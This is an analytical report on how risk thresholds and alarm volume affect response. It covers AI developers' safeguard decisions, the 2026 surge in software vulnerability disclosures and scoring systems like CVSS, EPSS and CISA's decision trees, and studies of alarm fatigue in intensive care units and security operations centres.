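If a safeguard would prevent harm 50 times as large as its cost, a developer should use it whenever the probability of that harm is above 2%. Filters that affect few customers may well meet this condition, which is why acting on "cannot rule out" made sense for Opus 4. A long halt that costs 20 times as much would be justified by the same harm only if the probability were above 40%. The harm would often be more severe at the higher danger threshold, so the required probability need not rise this much. Still, a developer would reasonably want better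 evidence before stopping than before switching on a filter.

However, the developer pays most of the cost, while other people would suffer most of the harm. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own interests would favour the cheap safeguard only when the probability that the model had crossed the threshold was above 20%. They would never favour the halt, even if the model had certainly crossed. This is a strong reason to have someone outside the company help decide whether a threshold has been crossed, particularly when the required response is expensive.

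Treating every new model as dangerous hinders safety work as well as business. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people defending computer networks. Its stricter controls also delayed research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), and the company had to prioritize that research when moving projects to the new environments. A developer that applied the same restrictions to a much weaker model would cause the same disruptions and prevent less harm.

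Some of the work of protecting a model doesn't have to be repeated in full for later ones. OpenAI expects in its framework that most releases will be able to reuse existing safeguards, and a secure training environment built for Astra can also hold its successors. This is a reason to give all plausible candidates the same basic protections, even when their grades are based on suspicion. Testing is harder to share between models. The GPT-6.2 models inherited Astra's grade and much of its protection, but they were easier to trick, and OpenAI could find that out only by testing them separately.

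## Sorting software flaws when over half are rated severe

Security teams can't study every software flaw, whereas AI developers release few enough models to test each one. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 106,057 CVEs from January to November 2026, 2.5 times as many as in the same months of 2025. Of those with a severity score, 54% were rated High or Critical, up from 43% a year earlier. A team that treats both ratings as urgent now has to prioritize more than half of new scored flaws.

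### What a CVSS score measures

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. The number people usually quote is the base score, which combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage an attacker could do by exploiting it. In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, the formula for a flaw whose damage stays within the affected component is:

Base score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × V × K × P × U

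C, I and A measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. V depends on whether someone can attack over a network, K on how complex the attack is, P on what access rights the attacker needs beforehand, and U on whether another user has to do something, such as open a file. The result is rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

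A flaw with the worst value for every input scores 9.8. If an attacker must already have administrator rights to exploit it, P falls from 0.85 to 0.27 and the score falls to 7.2, which is still rated High. Many flaws that an outsider couldn't exploit without a stolen password therefore score above a threshold of 7.0.

The formula doesn't account for whether anyone is attacking the software, how many people run it, or whether a working exploit exists. CVSS has optional adjustments for known attacks and for the user's own systems, but published scores usually omit them. Each input also has only a few possible values, so many flaws get exactly the same score. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks, names seven flaws that attackers tried to exploit in the first week of September 2026. Five of them score 9.8, so CVSS can't rank those five against each other. Another scores 6.1, so a team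 that fixed only High and Critical flaws would have left it unrepaired.

### Coverage and efficiency

A rule for choosing which flaws to fix can miss some that attackers exploit and flag others that they ignore. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule flags. Efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit.

FIRST's documentation for EPSS includes figures for a rule that flags every flaw scoring 7.0 or above on CVSS. They cover the 139,473 flaws that had a CVSS version 3 score on 1 October 2023, and any exploitation of those flaws over the following 30 days.

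| CVSS score | Exploited | Not seen exploited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 and above | 3,166 | 76,858 | 80,024 |
| Below 7.0 | 686 | 58,763 | 59,449 |
| All | 3,852 | 135,621 | 139,473 |

Coverage = 3,166 / 3,852 = 82%

Efficiency = 3,166 / 80,024 = 4.0%

The rule's high coverage comes largely from flagging 57% of all flaws. A team that picked 57% of them at random would expect to cover 57% of the exploited ones, so the rule is only about 1.4 times as good as chance. About 24 of every 25 flagged flaws had no observed attacks that month. Repairing them delays more urgent repairs, though the effort isn't always wasted, since an attacker might have used some of them later.

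Efficiency looks even lower when the count includes only new flaws. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, confirmed that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed flaws with scores of 7.0 or more in 2025. Epoch AI counted 19,605 High and Critical flaws published that year, which implies an efficiency of about 0.7%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because FIRST counted attacks on flaws of any age and detected them differently.

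*Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly security release for October 2026 had 1,415 advisories, of which Microsoft rated 85 critical. Attackers had already exploited one of the 1,415 flaws. A team that installed the critical repairs first would have fixed at most one exploited flaw with 85 repairs, an efficiency of at most 1.2% on the day of release.

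KEV, the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, has the opposite weakness. Its efficiency is close to 100% by construction, but its coverage can be poor. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports on decoy machines run by VulnCheck, which keeps its own, longer list of exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, the decoys recorded attacks using 61 of the flaws newly added to that list, only 12 of which were in KEV. VulnCheck sells this kind of data and has an interest in showing that KEV is incomplete, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to marketing. A catalogue of past attacks also can't warn the first victims. Attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws newly added to VulnCheck's list on or before their CVE publication dates.

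### Longer queues

AI models lengthen the queue of flaws by finding more of them. They can also saturate risk scores by making attacks easier to build, which removes differences that teams had used to set priorities.

Epoch AI counted 17,378 High and Critical flaws from January to November 2025 and 53,500 in the same months of 2026, about three times as many. Most of the increase came from a 2.5-fold rise in the number of scored flaws. The share rated High or Critical rose by a factor of only 1.24, from 43% to 54%. A team that could just keep up with severe flaws in 2025 would reach a third of them in 2026. The severity flag lost relatively little of its value, but it was already weak before the capability shift. By the earlier formula, a flag on 43% of items can make staff at most 2.3 times as effective as choosing at random, and a flag on 54% at most 1.9 times.

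It is also unclear whether flaws became more severe. Epoch AI uses the score from the organisation that issued the CVE where there is one, and issuers score differently. At a CVE Program forum in July, Erick Galinkin of the chipmaker Nvidia warned that AI-assisted reports can inflate severity, especially when someone asks a model for a number without making it work through the CVSS criteria one at a time. Trend Micro (2026) says the share of critical flaws roughly halved as the total grew, whereas in Epoch AI's data the Critical share of scored flaws rose from 9% in 2025 to 11% in 2026. The two probably draw on different sets of scores. The share rated High or Critical also peaked at 61% in August and was back to 51% by November.

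### Easier attacks

The best evidence that attacks have become easier to build comes from tests of AI models. If the Linux results for both models are measured against the same 1,724 flaws, the share with a working attack rose from about 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 55% for GPT-6 Cyber, released months later. For a security team that prioritized flaws AI could attack, the largest possible advantage over random choice would have fallen from about tenfold to less than twofold.

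Evidence from real attacks is weaker. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Some of this drop might have occurred even if attackers were no faster, because a flood of new flaws lowers the average age of the flaws available to them. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed, at about 200 compared with 194 and 196 in the two years before.

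By the third quarter, attackers were moving quickly. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline figure from Rapid7's data, and *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI appeared in just 8% of the incidents the company tracked. The 8% could be too low, because an investigator may not be able to tell whether an attacker had help from AI, but fast exploitation is not by itself evidence of AI.

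Google has identified one attacker who it believes used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Its analysts think AI may help attackers more in studying patches than in finding new flaws, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. A patch shows what was wrong with the old version, and a model can compare the two versions much faster than a person can. If Google's analysts are right, publishing a patch puts everyone who hasn't installed it in more danger than before and leaves less time for triage.

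Teams have long treated a public exploit as a reason to act sooner. *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026) counts more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 flaws with 2025 identifiers, about a fifth of the flaws published that year. Attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws by the end of December. Even if all of those had public exploits, attackers would have used no more than about 5% of the flaws with one. That is similar to the efficiency of the 7.0 rule, though the exploit flag marks far fewer flaws.

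Many of the supposed exploits don't work. Condon attributes part of the increase to AI-generated code that is broken or fake. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, adds that VulnCheck's reviewers most often reject a repository because it contains no exploit code. Checking whether the code runs can give a better signal than checking only whether a page exists, but it takes time. A flaw with no available exploit may still be dangerous, since a third of the 2025 flaws known to have been used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

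Whether a flaw has a working public exploit is still useful for sorting, though less than it used to be. It will be much less useful if attackers get models that can build exploits for most flaws on request. Sorting would then have to rely on evidence that someone is using an exploit, because anyone could have one.

### The US database stops scoring everything

Most organisations don't analyse new CVEs themselves. Many have relied on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records, a process it calls enrichment. On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record.

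NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. That is about 3,500 a month, roughly a fifth of the number of CVEs published in November 2026.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the three classes that now get priority:

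- flaws in KEV
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, as a 2021 executive order defines it

NIST still lists everything else but marks it as lowest priority, with no date for enrichment. It also moved backlogged flaws published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". The newsletter Resilient Cyber puts their number at about 29,000. None of them was in KEV, because NIST had always dealt with KEV flaws first. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular flaw.

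None of these classes uses a severity score. NIST could hardly have used its own scores, since producing them is part of the work it was trying to ration. It chose facts that someone can check before any analysis, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend training compute as a first filter for AI models. As a result, a serious flaw in software used mainly by, for example, European hospitals could wait indefinitely unless attackers exploit it or someone writes to NIST. NIST acknowledges that the criteria may miss flaws with a large potential impact.

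NIST also no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that submitted a flaw has already supplied one. This avoids duplicate work but removes a second opinion, whose value is disputed. IT Pro's *Security experts claim the CVE Program isn’t up to scratch anymore* (2025) describes a study of 1,552 open-source flaws disclosed in 2025 by Sonatype, a company that sells competing data. The NVD had not scored 64% of them, and scoring took more than six weeks on average. Sonatype judged fewer than one in five of the scores correct and considered 62% too high. If that is roughly right, much of the queue above 7.0 was there by mistake. Submitters' own scores may be no better, particularly where AI models write them.

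### A forecast overtaken within months

In June 2026, Jerry Gamblin and Eireann Leverett updated FIRST's forecast of the year's CVEs. They put volume 46% above the original forecast and expected roughly 66,000 flaws by the end of the year, according to APNIC's summary, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). Gamblin had set out data and methods for a nearly identical projection a month earlier.

Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, argues that most of the early growth came from a change in record-keeping. GitHub published 4,313 CVEs from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier, partly by assigning identifiers to flaws it had already listed under its own system. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837 by assigning identifiers to flaws that no other organisation had claimed. Flaws credited to AI were still less than 1% of the total.

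Gamblin then asked how many of these extra flaws needed urgent action, meaning that they were listed in KEV or had an EPSS-estimated chance of exploitation above 10%. The model projected that GitHub and VulnCheck would issue 10,800 new CVEs between May and December, only 69 of them urgent. This is good evidence that the early increase added little urgent work, but it covers only two issuers, and the later growth came largely from other issuers.

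| 2026 | Projected in May | Published |
|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 |
| June | 5,498 | 7,815 |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 |
| August | 5,499 | 12,252 |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 |
| October | 5,784 | 17,001 |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 |

The year's total passed 66,000 in September, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it had passed 100,000 by 18 November. Gamblin had warned that the projection assumed publishing habits would stay the same, but those habits changed. Microsoft averaged about 100 flaws a month before June and published 975 in September. That month, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that maintains KEV, cited a projection of 96,000 for the year, which was also too low.

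FIRST's original February forecast did better in one respect, because it had a wide margin of error. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. (Gamblin measured the overshoot against a lower February figure, 43,757.) About 11,600 new flaws in December would take the year's total above even the upper limit, and the first few days of the month brought 3,291.

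### Whether exploitation stayed flat

Exploitation rose in 2026, but much less than the number of published flaws. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half, 10% more than in the previous six months, while published CVEs rose 45%. Hinton relays figures from Cisco's Talos research group in October that show published flaws up 105% on a year earlier and additions to KEV up 37%.

Google's count rose faster. Greig reports 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. None of these series shows exploitation growing as fast as disclosure, but a security team that expected the number of urgent flaws to stay flat would have planned for too few.

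In the Talos figures, the ratio of exploited to published flaws fell by about a third, but this does not show that the average flaw became a third less dangerous. Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVEs, which adds records without changing what attackers do. Attackers also often take months or years to use a flaw, and 58% of the CVEs published from January to November came out in the last four months of that period, so most of them have had little time to be exploited.

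So far, attackers seem to exploit flaws that researchers found with help from AI about as often as flaws in general. Garrity traced 1,061 of these AI-assisted finds and found confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%. Fourteen cases are too few to settle much, and they date from before the summer surge.

### The dispute over how much to worry

At the CVE Program's forum on AI-enabled discovery on 30 July, Gamblin gave a talk titled "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". Gamblin argued that a CVE is only a name for a flaw, so a bigger catalogue mostly means that people are getting better at finding and recording problems. Gamblin added that few entries ever require urgent action, that words like "tsunami" push managers and vendors towards unhelpful responses, and that people should measure exploitation and repairs instead. Several people who work with CVE data made similar points, according to the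 CVE Program's notes (2026).

By contrast, Stig Palmquist, who works with the Perl programming community, said open-source maintainers were getting more duplicates and false alarms, often in AI-written reports so long that real findings were hard to spot. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation said the extra work was falling on projects with little money or staff. In written comments, participants described backlogs, burnout and tenfold increases in reports. Some said obviously bad AI reports were disappearing, but their replacements looked professional even when wrong, so they took longer to reject.

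Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different stages of the work. Gamblin's argument concerns published flaws, and a company choosing which patches to install can use KEV and EPSS to rule out most of them. A maintainer gets a report before the flaw has an identifier, an EPSS score or any record of attacks. Someone has to read each report to find out whether the flaw is real, and that work grows with the number of reports, regardless of what attackers do. Nothing in the exploitation data contradicts the forum's evidence of overload, but that evidence is fairly thin as measurement, since nearly half of the participants who answered handled incoming reports and the organisers themselves called the survey a beta test.

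Chris Nims of the bank Capital One questioned whether triage was worth the effort. Engineers can spend longer arguing about whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. Capital One has AI write repairs, and Nims said about 80% of the repairs discussed needed no changes, though people still review them. This approach can work for a bank that controls its own code and releases new versions often, but a hospital running software it can't modify, on machines it can't easily restart, still has to choose which flaws to address first.

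### Asking several questions instead of adding up a score

A decision tree is an alternative to a single score. An analyst answers a few questions in turn, and the combination of answers leads directly to an action. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the best-known version for software flaws, SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization). In CISA's form of SSVC, the questions are whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how much the attack would harm the organisation's mission and the public. The answers lead to one of four actions, from "Track" (repair on the normal schedule) to "Act" (repair as soon as possible). Software makers and software users can have different trees because they make different decisions.

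In June 2026, CISA made a similar approach compulsory for US civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the deadline for a repair using four questions:

- Is the affected machine exposed to the public internet?
- Is the flaw in KEV?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine or only partial control?

The order's tightest deadline is three days. It revokes two earlier orders, one of which set deadlines by severity tier, with 15 days for Critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 for High (ExecutiveGov, 2026). FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, is requiring its suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December (FedRAMP, 2026).

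Suppose an agency has two flaws that both score 9.8 on CVSS. One is in KEV and affects a public web server, and attackers can automate the attack. The other affects a laboratory machine with no internet connection, and nobody is known to have exploited it. The tree's four questions give the first a much higher priority. The tree also avoids Krisper's objection to arithmetic on ranked categories, because nobody adds or multiplies the answers.

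Four questions with two answers each give 16 combinations, so the tree can still separate flaws when one question gets the same answer for all of them. This is most likely to happen to the question about automation, since AI agents can increasingly carry out whole attacks. If its answer were always "yes", eight combinations would remain. Answers about internet exposure are much less likely to become uniform, because they depend on how an organisation has set up its own machines, which better AI models don't change. The same flaw can therefore be urgent on one machine and routine on another, and a score attached to the flaw alone can't reflect that difference.

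CISA publishes three of the four answers for every CVE. At November's rate, that means assessing more than 17,000 flaws a month, about five times NIST's monthly output in 2025, though the questions are simpler than full enrichment. Agencies have to answer the question about exposure themselves, and one that doesn't know which of its machines face the internet will get it wrong. The tree also sorts flaws only into coarse tiers. If 300 flaws share the three-day deadline and staff can repair only 100 in that time, the tree offers no way to choose which 100.

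## How people respond when most alarms sound

When a rule flags more items than staff can handle, the staff decide for themselves which flags to act on. Their decisions depend heavily on what they have learned from earlier alarms. In most of the settings that researchers have studied, people had learned that alarms are usually wrong.

### Why good detectors give mostly false alarms

Signal detection theory sorts an alarm system's results into four outcomes. A real danger either sets off the alarm (a hit) or doesn't (a miss), and a harmless event either sets it off (a false alarm) or doesn't. The hit rate h is the share of real dangers that set off the alarm, the false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless events that do, and the base rate b is the share of all events that are dangerous. The probability that an alarm is true is:

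P(true) = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a computer network produces a million events a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events. It gives 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are true. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes that this happens even with very sensitive detectors set to very strict thresholds.

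Raising the threshold makes each alarm more believable, but the detector then misses more attacks. If its readings for harmless events and attacks form two bell curves of equal width, their means must be 4.65 standard deviations apart to give the rates above. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 then lowers the hit rate to about 82%.

| Situation | Attacks | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Attacks without an alarm |
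|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 1 |
| Higher threshold | 100 | 82 | 100 | 45% | 18 |
| Original threshold, 100 times as many attacks | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% | 100 |

The last row shows how an extreme capability shift could look. If AI tools made attacks 100 times as common, half of the alarms would be true, even though the detector had not improved. Staff would have more reason to trust each alarm, but they would have about twice as many alarms to check. A team with time to check 1,000 alarms a day would find about 10 of the 100 attacks before the change and about 500 of the 10,000 after it.

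### Matching responses to reliability

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

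Matching is usually a poor strategy. Someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms catches only a quarter of the real dangers. Under the earlier rule, precaution is worthwhile when p > C / H, so if answering an alarm costs a tenth as much as the harm it could prevent, a person should answer every alarm at all three reliabilities. If answering costs more than the expected benefit, the person should answer none. Matching makes sense only if people can tell which alarms are more likely to be true, and then the benefit comes from that extra information.

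The participants were students in a laboratory, and ignoring an alarm posed no real danger. Nurses and security analysts have more at stake, but their alarms are also far less reliable than 25%.

### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day.

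Four nurse scientists then checked all 12,671 alarms for six serious heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. A single patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's leads, set off 5,725 of these alarms. Even if every one of those was false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false. The checked alarms were about 3% of those that made a sound, so the 88.8% may not apply to the rest.

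Many of the true alarms did not require treatment either. The monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 168 times, excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds or longer, the point at which guidelines recommend drugs. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded, so their study shows that the conditions for alarm fatigue existed, but not how much harm it did. They cite the case of a hospital patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

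Asking staff how tired of alarms they feel is a weak substitute for observing them. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a German survey of 70 nurses, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, but a sample that small could easily miss a real difference. Some hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they felt no fatigue from unhelpful alerts because they didn't rely on them, so a questionnaire could record people who have stopped relying on alerts as the least affected.

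### Repeated reminders

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinics' software showed these clinicians nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders they received.

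Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder with each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats.

If the first of these relationships is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Going from the median of 3.2 reminders per visit to 4.2 would increase reminders by 31% but cut the acceptance rate by 30%, so clinicians would accept about 8% fewer overall. However, the study was observational, and clinicians who get more reminders may differ in other ways. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how many illnesses each clinician's patients had, but had no data on interruptions or time pressure.

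Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people respond less to an alert as they get used to it, and found little sign of this. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, especially since an earlier trial they cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

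### Security analysts

Companies run security operations centres, where analysts check alarms from automated tools that look for intruders. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often gave false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and estimates varied widely. One survey participant reported one real threat in every 100 alerts, and another reported 50 in every 200.

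In the interviews, analysts often used "false positive" to describe correct detections. Most of the alarms they dismissed were what one of them called benign triggers, where the tool detects what it was built to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a tool may report every machine with a vulnerable version of Java at a company that has decided to keep using that version.

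Alahmadi and colleagues also recount the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new tool detected the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Target's staff had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. Most centres avoid such automatic responses because they expect false alarms to trigger them and disrupt the business, so a person has to act on every alarm.

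Measurements from working systems confirm that real attacks are rare among alerts. Yang (2024) counted 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 at an American supercomputing centre, which had confirmed only 227 attacks in the two decades to 2022. Even if all those attacks had happened in the last five years, there would have been about 500,000 alerts for each. One attack can set off many alerts, so this ratio does not show what share of alerts were true. A 2026 research review, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cites a figure of about 0.01% for the share of daily alerts that were true in one large organisation.

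Analysts can still judge individual alarms well when they have time. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases made from real alarms at the analysts' own European centre. They correctly decided whether the alarm was true in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. An analyst who dismisses an alarm for the wrong reason may later dismiss a real attack that looks similar, and colleagues who read the explanation may repeat the mistake. Six cases can't show how the same analysts perform after hundreds of alarms, when fatigue would matter.

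### True alarms that nobody has ranked

A nurse whose monitor is usually wrong has good reason to distrust the next alarm, and a more accurate monitor would help. By contrast, a security team with 500 dangerous flaws and time to fix 100 may trust every alarm and still not know where to start, because, as in the thousand-item example, a flag on most items gives little information about which are worst. Making the flag more accurate would not help the team, and suppressing alarms would hide real dangers.

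Most of the experimental evidence concerns distrust of alarms. In the study by Bliss and colleagues, at most 75% of the alarms were true, and the students only had to judge whether to believe an alarm, not choose among several real dangers. If people matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, they would answer every alarm once all of them were true, which is impossible when there are more alarms than they have time to answer.

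The clinic reminders come closer, since a reminder about an overdue vaccine is usually correct. Ancker and colleagues still treat repeated reminders as probably uninformative, and therefore similar to false alarms. They also describe a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week lowered the odds that recipients remembered a message's content by 41%. For someone with a 50% chance of remembering, one more message per week would reduce that chance to about 37%. This suggests that volume alone can reduce attention even when the messages are genuine, although the result concerns whether people remembered the messages, not whether they acted on them.

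However, an influential review of drug alerts found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode, and a later study found the same. None of these studies gave people a long list of true and equally urgent alarms and time to respond to only some of them. The claim that such a list causes alarm fatigue is therefore a plausible extrapolation.

A true alarm can look false to the person who ignores it. In the month that FIRST measured, attackers exploited about one in 25 of the software flaws that score 7.0 or above on CVSS. A team that doesn't fix one of these flaws will usually see nothing bad happen for weeks, even if the score was correct. If people learn from what follows an alarm, they may come to treat correct severity ratings much as the students treated unreliable alarms. Open-source maintainers also have to read professional-looking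 reports of flaws that may not exist, so they face both false alarms and true alarms that look false.

### The colour-coded terror alert

The United States ran a public risk scale of this kind from 2002 to 2011. The Homeland Security Advisory System had five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). It started at yellow on 12 March 2002, and the national level never fell below that. According to a chronology from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the national level rose to orange five times, for a total of 93 days. The last of these periods ended on 9 January 2004, and the national level stayed at yellow for the remaining seven years.

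Later changes to the alert level applied only to particular industries. The level reached red once, for three days in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain to the United States. The rest of commercial aviation went to orange at the same time, and DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) shows it still at orange in November 2010. During those four years, a traveller who saw "orange" at an airport could not tell from it whether that day was more dangerous than any other.

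The scale therefore stayed near its middle for the country and near its top for airlines, so the two lowest levels had no practical use. The Congressional Research Service (2005) had already listed other problems, including vague warnings, a lack of specific protective measures and the cost of each change.

A 2009 review by the Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force found public indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. The task force thought the system's main flaw was that the alert level rose more easily than it fell. Officials risk more blame for an attack if they have lowered the alert than if they have left it up. The task force recommended that any raised level drop automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. It also wanted to cut the five levels to three, with "guarded" as the normal state. Its members split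 evenly on whether to keep the colour codes.

The same review found that the system had worked reasonably well for governments and companies. They had planned what to do at each level, whereas the public heard a colour and had little to do in response. OpenAI's shared Critical grade remains useful to its own staff because they also have a plan for what to do at that level.

In 2011, DHS replaced its colour-coded alerts with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent". Each alert would describe a particular threat and, according to the City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*, have an end date. Alerts would no longer continue indefinitely, but the threshold for issuing one was so high that DHS had issued none by December 2015, as its *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* acknowledged. The update added a lower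 category, the bulletin, for general trends.

Silence can be as hard to interpret as a permanent warning. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion article, criticized DHS on 1 March for issuing nothing since American and Israeli strikes on Iran began the day before, although the department had published a bulletin after similar strikes in June 2025. DHS had posted on its website that a lapse in funding had stopped updates, so the public couldn't tell whether officials saw no increased danger or nobody was updating the page.

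### Whether remedies work

The obvious remedy is to remove alarms that people ignore. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired irrelevant drug alerts. The rate could have fallen this much even if pharmacists paid no more attention than before. If they override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 of the overridden ones, they now override 430 of 500, which is 86%, and accept the same 70 as before. To find out whether attention has improved, a hospital has to compare responses to the alerts it kept, before and after the change.

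Changing the limits that set off an alarm is another approach. One patient in Drew and colleagues' study had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of about 130 to 135, just above the hospital's limit of 130. The monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising that patient's limit to 150 and turning the repeated rhythm alarm into a silent message would have removed most of them.

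However, changing the default alarm limits may not be enough. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, changed the default settings on heart monitors in one intensive care unit and trained the nurses, but concluded that the two measures together were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. A default has to suit every patient on the unit, and Drew and colleagues' figures show how many alarms can come from one patient when it doesn't.

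A short delay can remove alarms with less risk if the danger takes time to develop, though waiting a minute would be reckless when a heart has stopped. One sign of poor blood flow to the heart is a shift in part of its electrical signal that lasts at least a minute. In the one unit that monitored this, 91% of the 6,196 alarms ended sooner than that. A one-minute delay would have cut the average from 200 alarms a day to about 17 and kept every alarm that lasted long enough to meet the definition.

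Graded urgency, with different sounds or displays for more serious alarms, depends on grading the alarms correctly. The monitor's manufacturer had set one slow ventricular rhythm to produce a silent message. The San Francisco hospital had changed it to a two-beep warning, which sounded 4,361 times in the month, although guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, reports that graded alerts, a requirement to justify overrides, and machine-learning filters were each feasible in single-hospital studies. Feasibility is a low standard, because a filter can work as designed and still hide alerts that staff need to see.

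A small trial can show that a remedy makes a ward quieter, but can hardly show that the ward is still as safe. For that, it must also count the real dangers that staff missed, and these are rare. The five units in San Francisco had 12 life-threatening episodes of sustained ventricular tachycardia in a month. To be 95% confident that a new setting misses fewer than 5% of such episodes, a hospital would need about 60 in a row without a miss, or five months of data from all five units. In practice it would need more, because several episodes often come from the same patient.

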